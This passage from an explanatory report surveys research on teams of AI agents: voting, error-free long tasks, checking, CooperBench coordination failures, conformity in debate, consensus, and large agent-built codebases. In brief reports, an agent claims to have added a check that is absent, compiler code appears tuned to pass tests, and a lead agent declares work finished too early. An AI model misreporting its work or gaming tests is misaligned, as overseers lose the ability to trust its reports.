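Two different agents thus did slightly better than 16 identical ones. But a vote between two agents can't correct a mistake, because they either agree or tie. If chance breaks the ties, the pair's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. The pair's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as a stronger model, a helpful persona or the way of breaking ties. The 65.3% also averages over teams of each of the three models, so the best of the three may have done better.

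Mixed teams usually score little or no better than their best member. Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, while its best judge alone scored 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that majority votes beat the strongest member in only about 10% of three-model teams. Every team had a member that correctly answered some questions its strongest model missed, but the vote usually failed to select those answers.

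Mixing models reduces redundancy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compares debating teams made up only of Qwen2.5-7B agents with teams that also included Llama and Ministral models. Mixing raised the ceiling on the effective number of agents from 1.8 to 2.9 on difficult mathematics problems, and from 1.2 to about 1.8 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. These ceilings reflect how often agents gave the same answer, right or wrong, after they had influenced each other.

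The evidence for combining different models is clearer for checking than for voting. In a vote, weaker models can outvote the best one, whereas a checker from another model family can flag a mistake and leave the decision to the best model.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample to the pessimistic view of long tasks and identical agents. Its system, MAKER, solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and made only one move. It received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions.

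Several agents worked on each move independently, and the system kept asking for answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has k + j votes, and this exact sequence of votes has the probability

p<sup>k+j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>j</sup>

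Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with the probability

(1 − p)<sup>k+j</sup> × p<sup>j</sup>

The first of these is (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup> times as large as the second, whatever j is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total probabilities of a right and a wrong decision. Since one of the answers eventually wins, these add up to 1, and

P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

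For s moves in a row, we raise this to the power s:

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>

GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance of completing the puzzle is practically zero without voting, 35% if the chosen move must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three, the margin MAKER used. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

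Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. A short description of the disks contained everything an agent needed to know about earlier moves. Each answer was short and had one correct form, so a program could count matching votes. The researchers could also measure p in advance, because the strategy determines the right move in every position.

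Most importantly, MAKER's errors were close to random. Two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves never got the same move wrong. MAKER also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning and tended to be wrong on the same moves. Even so, one move took 18 rounds to decide.

The formula applies only if p is above one half on every move. If p is 0.4 on a move, a lead of three votes gives the right decision 23% of the time and a lead of ten only 2%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places. It used the same voting rule with a lead of three, but did not discard suspicious answers. With GPT-5.2, voting solved the 288-move version in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter 255-move version, which contained moves the model consistently got wrong.

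In the proposed method, agents also plan eight moves ahead when votes on a move differ, because a wrong move may cause visible trouble later. The method solved both versions in every run. The difficult moves differed between models, so a mixed-model team might also get past moves that one model repeatedly gets wrong.

MAKER shows that sequential tasks can be done reliably, but it doesn't make them faster. Agents can vote on one move in parallel, but they can't start the next move until that vote is decided. If each move took two seconds, the puzzle would take 24 days no matter how many agents voted.

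### Tests, proof checkers and opinions

An external check relies on something other than a model's judgment, such as the result of running a program, so it can reveal mistakes that every copy of a model would make. In the subscription example, a test with a customer who joins on January 31 would expose the assumption that every month has 30 days. But if the agent that wrote the code also writes the test, it may use the same assumption to calculate the expected date, and the incorrect code would pass.

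Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so some wrong programs pass. Suppose a set of tests accepts every right program and one wrong program in five. Passing the tests then multiplies the odds that a program is right by 5, compared with 2.5 for the poor checker. If a worker is right 80% of the time and the two checks' errors are independent, a program that passes both is right 98.0% of the time.

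A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Its f is close to zero, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how many copies agreed with it. However, it checks the proof only against the formal statement it receives. If an agent translates a theorem into formal language and accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and the checker will accept a valid but useless proof.

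The advantage of checking therefore depends on the task. A program can verify a completed Sudoku by checking each row, column and box, which is much easier than solving it. But a model confirming a date or a legal rule from memory needs the same knowledge as the model that supplied it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on logic and mathematics problems than on questions of fact. An agent can make a factual check less dependent on the model's memory by looking up a source.

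### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Faster production doesn't help if outputs have to wait for a check. Suppose each agent finishes a code change every 30 minutes, and the full set of tests takes ten minutes and has to run on the latest version before each merge. The team can merge at most six changes an hour, which is the output of three agents. Twenty agents produce 40 changes an hour, so the queue grows by 34 every hour.

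Testing several changes together shortens the queue but lets errors compound again. If each change has a 5% chance of breaking something, a batch of five passes 77% of the time and a batch of ten only 60%. When a batch fails, someone has to find the faulty change.

In a sequential task, each check also lengthens the critical path, unless agents continue before they know the result and risk redoing that work. Suppose a task has 100 one-minute steps, each 99% reliable, and a flawless check takes one minute. When a check finds an error, the agent returns to the last point that passed.

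| When the agent checks | Average total time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 202 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 122 minutes |
| Only at the end | 276 minutes |

Checking after every step takes up half the time, while checking only at the end means repeating the whole task in almost two out of three cases.

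## Agreement between agents

Agents can share a mistake and give the same wrong answer, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is right. It is also weak evidence that they can work together, because two agents may see a problem the same way and still make changes that break each other's work.

### Answers, plans and promises

Suppose the order page of a web shop loads slowly, and two agents look into it. Both conclude that the product photos are too large, but their plans for fixing this are incompatible. One plans to convert the photos to a smaller format and delete the originals. The other plans to keep the files as they are and have the page load them only when the customer scrolls down. If both agents carried out their plans, the page would request photos that no longer exist.

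Agents can also have compatible plans without agreeing on the answer. If one agent thinks a website is slow because of its photos and another thinks the database is the cause, the first can shrink the photos while the second speeds up the database, and neither interferes with the other's work.

Agents also have to do what they agreed to do. Suppose the agent that converts the photos promises to keep the originals until its partner has changed the page to use the new files. The two plans are now compatible, but the page still breaks if the agent deletes the originals early.

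Sometimes agents only appear to agree. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had pairs of agents solve small mazes. Each agent's map hid about half of the squares, and both agents had to approve every move. In one dialogue, two copies of Grok 3 agreed that square (1, 2) was a wall, but they were referring to different squares because one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mix-up.

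Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models this way, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when one agent had both partial maps. The single agent had to combine the same information, so the difference comes from having to combine it through conversation. Having a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one took over removed much of the loss, which suggests that agents benefit from settling on a shared description early.

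### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents can make compatible plans and keep to them. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each add a different new feature to the same library. One version of the code can include both features and pass both sets of tests, but the features usually affect the same parts of the code. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted.

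Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and worked on a separate copy of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, and each message arrived before the recipient's next step. When both agents had finished, a program merged their changes. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, a single agent received both descriptions and built both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take twice as many as the single agent.

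| Model | One agent | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Khatua and colleagues report a 25% success rate for GPT-5 and Claude in pairs, roughly half the solo rate. All five models did worse in pairs than alone, although the pairs had more actions available.

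The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. For four of the five models, the messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in different ways. But they made no significant difference to success.

Messages between agents gave no advantage in the final results, partly because the benchmark repairs many conflicts itself. If an ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, the software tries to keep both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, then has a small language model fix what remains. With only the ordinary merge, messages raised success from 13.9% to 20.4% for GPT-5 and from 12.3% to 16.7% for Claude. The repairs helped pairs without messages more, which removed this advantage. Messages could therefore be more useful to teams that have no such repair step.

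To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent knows what its partner is doing but works as if the partner were not doing it | 42% | Both agents announced their changes to the same file, but one went ahead as if the other's code would not be there |
| Commitment: an agent does not do what it promised | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and reported success, but the merged code had no such check |
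| Communication: agents do not exchange the information or decisions they need | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply |

A communication failure can prevent agents from agreeing on a plan, and a commitment failure breaks a plan they already had. In an expectation failure, the agents have told each other their plans but have not made them fit together. The shares are uncertain because the counts are small (42% is 21 runs and 26% is 13), and another sample could easily rank the causes differently.

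One pair of agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, but failed because neither noticed that they had contradicted each other about a default setting. Both had to extend a function that groups a list, for example users by state. The first agent had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups, and the second had to add a setting for reversing the order of the groups. They discussed in detail which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both settings, but it reported the wrong default for the first one, so that "CA" and "ca" would count as different. Its partner had mentioned the correct default earlier.

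Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect what the code should do. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told agents to prevent merge conflicts and to divide files into separate line ranges but didn't ask them to compare default values or other behavior.

Some pairs coordinated well. In one, an agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, including who would edit the shared file, and asked its partner to pick one. The partner chose the first, and both followed it. Such exchanges were rare but more common in successful runs than in failed ones.

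### Social intelligence or missing information

The researchers attribute the losses to a lack of social intelligence, meaning the ability to understand others, communicate well and coordinate actions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), senior author Diyi Yang calls it "the key bottleneck for AI collaboration". The article describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a piece of code because it would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add that code along with its own. The partner's version, which contained an error, ended up in the merged program and failed the tests.

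Each agent in a pair has less information than the solo agent. The solo agent reads both feature descriptions, sees all the code it has written and can run the combined program. An agent in a pair knows its partner's feature only through messages and can't test its own code together with its partner's. A drop in success could therefore come from poor social skills or from this isolation.

Two results in the October 2026 conference version of the study favor the social explanation. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. People, at least, can therefore do the tasks without shared code. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

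Some of these failures may still be ordinary programming mistakes, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt. If each agent succeeded again 85% of the time, both would succeed in 72% of runs, so 28% would fail even with perfect coordination.

A small experiment with larger teams needs a similar correction. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger teams have more trouble coordinating, but they don't say whether those teams also had to build more features. They probably did, because each agent receives one feature in the benchmark's cooperative setting, according to *docs* (ProKil, 2026), a developer's description of changes to the software. A team of four would then have to pass four sets of tests instead of two.

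If each feature succeeds independently with the same probability q, the chance that all features succeed is q² for two agents, q³ for three and q⁴ for four. The two-agent value is 0.686, so q is 0.828.

| Agents | Observed success | Expected if features succeed independently | Expected if every pair of features must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% | 56.8% | 32.3% |
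| 4 | 30.0% | 47.1% | 10.4% |

More than half of the fall from 68.6% to 30.0% would thus occur even if adding agents caused no extra trouble. The rest could come from coordination, because four features form six pairs that might conflict. The last column shows the predicted rates if each pair fits with probability 0.686, independently of the others. The observed rates lie between the two predictions.

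The experiment is too small to show much more. With 46 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points. These tasks were also unusually easy, since two agents succeeded on them far more often than on the full benchmark.

### A rerun with shared code

In May 2026, the CooperBench project published new results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some pairs of agents could now share code through Git, a program that records changes and combines versions. Other pairs worked as a team of a lead and a member, with a shared task list and folder. The lead had to combine both agents' work before submitting it. ProKil describes a pilot on 50 tasks that also included pairs that could only send messages.

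| Setup | Pilot, 50 tasks | Full benchmark | Median time, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48% | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | – | – |
| Two agents with shared Git | 56% | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 62% | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, no formal requests | 70% | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The pilot is strong evidence that isolation contributes to the gap. When they could only exchange messages, pairs of agents running on GPT-5.5 succeeded about half as often as a single agent, much like the older models. Access to each other's code more than doubled their success rate, although the model and its social abilities were the same. But the messages-only score is probably lower than it would have been in January, because the new procedure did not repair merge conflicts. If a merge failed, the software tested only one agent's changes.

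The pilot's ranking of close results is unreliable. Pairs with shared Git solved 28 of the 50 tasks and the single agent solved 24, but in a second set of runs on this subset, the pairs solved 25 and the single agent 27. On the full benchmark, the pairs scored about five points lower than the single agent.

The lead-and-member team beat the single agent by about six points. In the 50-task tests, the team succeeded on 62% of tasks, compared with about a third without the shared folder and about 40% without the task list. A tool for formal requests and replies made no clear difference. The most useful additions gave the agents a shared record of the code and the work.

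This team was slower than a single agent, even though its two agents built their features at the same time. After the member finished, the lead typically worked for 2 minutes and 12 seconds more to combine the changes and rerun the tests. The project has no cost data for these runs, so a single agent with the same budget might have done equally well. In 87% of the team's failures, the tests could not start, usually because the combined code was broken.

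Sharing code also created a new problem. In 32% of the pairs with Git, both agents submitted identical changes. The project attributes this to agents copying each other's code until both had only one of the two features. But identical changes can also be correct, as in a pair ProKil describes where both agents had merged both features and their submissions passed every test.

### Agreeing too easily

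Agents that change their answers to match their peers can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to calculate when discussion does more harm than good. Let p be the share of agents that are right. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability g, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability h. After one round, the expected share is

p<sub>next</sub> = p + (1 − p)g − ph

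The gains and losses balance at the conformity threshold

p* = g / (g + h)

Discussion can make agents less accurate overall even when wrong agents are more likely than right ones to change their minds. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 20% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. Discussion then lowers accuracy if it starts above 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 66.7%, and raises it if it starts below. Agents that start at 80% accuracy fall to 76% after one round and 73.2% after two. Right agents initially outnumber wrong ones four to one, so more agents are misled than corrected, even though each right agent is only half as likely to switch. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% and then 58.5%.

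Discussion can also make the team's answer less accurate while making the average agent more accurate. The majority vote of five independent agents, each with 60% accuracy, is right 68.3% of the time. With the same g and h, one round of discussion raises each agent's accuracy to 62%. If all five agents then always give the same answer, their vote is right only 62% of the time.

An outside check can raise the threshold. If a test blocks nine out of ten harmful changes and no helpful ones, h falls to 0.01 and the threshold rises to 95.2%. The model assumes, for simplicity, that g and h stay the same however many peers are right. Real agents are probably less likely to abandon a wrong answer when all their peers share it.

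When five Llama 3.1 8B agents debated exam questions in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's study, all five ended with the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time. Five answers generated independently were unanimous and wrong 2.4% of the time. A user who trusts unanimous answers would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied what happens when one agent knows more than the others. In one task, four agents had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about the items. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and the researchers measured how far the result was from NASA's ranking. They also used a similar task about a fire at sea and one about a student election. All agents in these tasks ran on older models, either Claude 3.5 Haiku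 or GPT-4o-mini.

On the moon task, the teams' error was 79% larger than that of the expert alone. It was 82% larger when the researchers told the teams who the expert was, so finding the expert was not the main difficulty. Telling the teams also made no clear difference on the sea task, where their error was 56% larger without being told and 59% larger when told. It helped somewhat on the election task, where the figure fell from 99% to 74%. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is.

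The transcripts suggest that agents treat the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent called these valid points but proposed moving the unit to eighth place as a compromise. In the moon and election tasks, compromise correlated with worse team performance, and deference to the expert correlated with better performance. These correlations were not significant in the sea task.

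Giving every agent's ranking equal weight would also explain why teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four. Suppose the expert ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. The average is 9th with two agents, 7th with four and 6th with eight. A saboteur's influence would shrink in the same way as teams grow. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to spoil the result, the teams' rankings became only slightly worse.

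The study also tested teams of stronger models, some including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five benchmarks. Here the expert on each question was a model that had answered it correctly alone, if there was one. The table gives the share of correct answers on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | At least one member right alone |
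|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% maximum loss reported in the study's summary comes from teams on Humanity's Last Exam that were not told who the expert was, although the summary attributes it to teams that knew. The uninformed teams scored 28%, compared with 47.5% in the last column. Teams that were told scored 36%, a loss of 24%. The best single model scored 29%, only one question more than the uninformed teams. MATH-500 was the only benchmark where uninformed teams trailed the best model by more than two points.

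The last column is a demanding standard, because a team can reach it only by recognizing the right answer whenever any member has it, even by luck. Telling the team who the expert is provides much of this information, which no real team would have. The benchmarks therefore support a weaker conclusion than the ranking tasks do, namely that a discussion among different models usually does about as well as the best model and fails to use much of what the others know.

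Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not compare models with and without this training. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that agents trying to agree on a number mostly moved toward the average of their positions.

### Consensus in large groups

Some decisions, such as what to call a new database field, have no right answer, and a team only needs everyone to choose the same option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether groups of agents can agree in this way without a leader. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and could change its own.

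Let m be the difference between the shares of agents that hold the two options. The probability that an agent picks the first option was approximately

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first option. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 60%, the share that already holds it, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority grows quickly. For all agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

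For most models, β fell as the group grew. The largest group that could reliably agree had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with an informal human group of roughly 200 people. But the human figure is an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, which is a different task from reading a list of choices.

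*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the limit. In its tests, an agent recognized a three-to-one majority perfectly at every list length, but had more trouble recognizing a narrow majority as the list grew. The limit may therefore come from difficulty reading the list rather than from how agents influence each other, in which case software that counts the choices and gives each agent the totals might remove it. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this possibility and found that list length barely affected the models' performance on simple counting tasks. Both results could be true if agents count less carefully when the prompt asks them to choose.

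When the options do matter, a group may reach consensus for reasons unrelated to its members' initial views. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had agents discuss a topic with their neighbors in a network. In the classical model of this process, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbors' opinions, so the final consensus depends on everyone's initial opinions. The agents usually reached a consensus, at about the speed the classical model predicts, but the opinion they settled on depended mostly on the topic and the language model's own bias.

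*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports the same kind of error. Averaging predicted an agent's next opinion reasonably well but gave the wrong final consensus. A small bias can have this effect if it acts in every round. Suppose agents start with an average opinion of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each round moves the group a tenth of the way toward 0.8. The average is 0.35 after one round, close to the 0.3 that pure averaging predicts, but it is 0.74 after twenty.

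Consensus is harder to reach when agents want different things. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most of the open models could not agree on a color unless every agent could communicate with the whole group. When agents could send messages only locally, most models formed groups that were no larger, and sometimes smaller, than those formed by agents moving at random. Llama 3 8B was one of two models that formed larger groups with local messages than with none, possibly because its agents already preferred red.

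## Dividing large software projects among many agents

In 2026, several companies had teams of agents write programs of 100,000 lines or more. Three of these projects are documented well enough to show how the division of work affected the result. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had agents at Anthropic write a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) had agents translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust.

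| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly GPT-5.2 | Mostly a pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | 64 during the translation |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week | About ten days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens, no price given | About $165,000 |
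| Product | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 1 million lines |

The browser's peak number of agents comes from Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). All three accounts come from employees of companies that sell agents, and no one gave a single agent the same project and budget. The projects can therefore show which divisions of work failed and what replaced them, but not how much more the teams achieved than one agent could have.

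### A C compiler and its tests

Carlini's 16 agents each worked on their own copy of the code, with no orchestrator and no messages between them. An agent chose a task, such as handling "if" statements, and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim and that agent had to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted the claim. A new session then started with an empty context, and the agent read the project's notes to find out what to do next.

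The agents could divide the work this way because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests. Each failing test was a separate subtask that came with its own check. A large supply of tests also kept agents out of each other's way. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give the probability that at least two of N agents choose the same one of K files at random:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

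If 16 agents each pick a failing test at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is 22% with 500 tests, 72% with 100, and almost 100% with 20. These collisions are harmless if agents claim tests before starting work, because an agent that finds its test taken can pick another, as long as other tests remain. When the compiler that Carlini's agents were building passed 99% of its tests, Carlini had each agent try to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite.

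The agents got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. This is a real example of the problem in the invented program, whose ten bugs hide one another.

Carlini split the task again with the help of GCC, an established C compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by switching some of them to GCC.

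If the new compiler gets 24 of 3,000 files wrong and each agent uses it on its own random selection of 125, each agent has one faulty file on average. Two agents with one faulty file each have a 1 in 24 chance of having the same one. An agent can find its faulty file by halving the selection seven times. Some real faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had translated both of two particular files, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

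After this change, the same number of agents running the same model made progress again, which is good evidence that the division of the task had been the obstacle. However, GCC also helped each agent locate the bugs, so it would probably have sped up a single agent too.

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but could not fix every problem. The compiler still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage is more than 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32 kilobytes.

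Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, inspected the code and describes it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) as a competent textbook design. The first major commit, or saved set of changes, already laid out the basic architecture, so the agents had a well-known division into modules to work with early on. A less familiar kind of program might not offer one. Lattner also found design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem.

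harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that a copy of SQLite compiled with Claude's compiler gave correct results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a benchmark. With GCC's optimizations turned off, the same benchmark took 10.3 seconds. A single query accounted for 98% of the longer time, and simple operations were only slightly slower. Carlini had made one agent responsible for producing efficient code, but that evidently wasn't enough.

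In the same tests, Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but linking them into one program failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini, however, reports a kernel that boots. That demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the difference.

### Cursor's planners and workers

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes several designs that Cursor tried and abandoned. In the first multi-agent design, all agents had equal roles and used one shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without holding the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

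If waiting were the only cost, Gunther's formula would give this result for a contention σ between 0.30 and 0.47. Each agent would then need the lock for 30% to 47% of its working time, but updating a task list should take only moments. Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered only one task. An agent that found a task locked could work on another, whereas Cursor's agents all waited for the same file.

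Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent was responsible for a large part of the browser. Carlini's agents had no such responsibilities either, but failing tests gave them specific problems to solve. The two projects also used different models, so the tests may not be the whole explanation.

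In the next design, a planner wrote a plan, a lead agent gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round lasted until the slowest worker finished, and the plan could not change during a round. Cursor therefore had the lead agent plan continuously. With about ten duties, from research to merging code, this agent began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, and declare the project finished too early.

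In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner one report with its results, concerns and discoveries. The planner can then create new tasks, so a discovery can change the plan without every agent having to read about it. Lin told Willison that most commits caused no merge conflicts, because the planners gave workers parts that rarely overlapped.

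Cursor also removed an agent that reviewed and merged all the work, because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. It stopped requiring every commit to be fully correct, since a single typo could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors and reached a peak of about 1,000 commits per hour. Lin notes that such a system needs a final repair pass before a release.

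The program's structure also affected speed. When the browser was one large unit, hundreds of agents compiled it at the same time and overloaded the disk. In a later run, the agents split it into many self-contained packages, spent far less time waiting for compilation, and had several times the throughput.

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that a build of the published browser stopped with 34 errors and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. At the peak rate, 100 commits represent only six minutes of work, so these failures are weak evidence about the code during the rest of the week. But they do show that Cursor published the code without a successful repair pass. Cursor's engineer replied on Hacker News that a newer version fixed the build.

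When Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison a week later, it displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly and with JavaScript turned off. Although the browser was supposed to be new, the agents had used existing libraries for some parts, including page layout. Lin attributes this to instructions that didn't specify which parts the agents had to write themselves.

The critic then built a simple browser with one agent. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that the browser displayed Willison's blog correctly except for a missing image. The comparison is informal, because a skilled engineer guided the agent and the two browsers had different goals. Still, a basic browser evidently doesn't require a million lines, so the size of Cursor's program is a poor measure of what its agents achieved.

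### Rewriting an existing program

The Bun rewrite has the best evidence of a usable product. Willison (2026) reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, and that few people noticed any change other than a 10% faster start on Linux.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own copy of the code. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every commit went through two reviews for faults. According to *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, the agents did not compile the code during this phase. They could therefore translate one part before the parts it depended on existed.

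A translation is easier to divide than a new program because the old code already settles most design questions. If one file calls a function in another, two agents can translate the files separately, since both can read what the function does and what inputs it takes. But they still have to express the function and its inputs the same way in Rust. These dependencies caused trouble when Sumner first tried to compile the result and got about 1,600 errors. Agents fixed them package by package in roughly 12 hours.

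Bun's test suite contains a million assertions (individual checks of the program's behavior) and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The agents could therefore test the new version against the old version's requirements without first deciding what to test.

Cursor's agents also rewrote part of the company's product, replacing the web framework Solid with React. Over more than three weeks, they added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's early automatic checks but still needed careful review when Lin described it.

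Ready-made tests and separable files probably explain much of the success of these rewrites. The C compiler project fits this explanation, since its agents worked well on independent tests but stalled on the kernel. But the projects also differed in models, budgets and human supervision. Companies are more likely to publicize a successful rewrite than a failed one, so we don't know how often projects with good tests and separable files fail.

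### Shared workspaces

Cho and Lee report a smaller test that includes a single agent. In their system, AgentRoom, agents edit the same files at the same time, and software merges the changes character by character. This preserves every agent's text, so if two agents write conflicting versions of a function, both may remain in the file. To help avoid this, agents can use a tool to claim a file, and the claim fails if another agent already has the file.

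The table gives average quality scores for a financial ledger program of at least 15 files, written with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model assigned the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents, separate copies merged at the end | 0.456 |
| Two agents, shared files | 0.575 |
| Two agents, shared files and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 |
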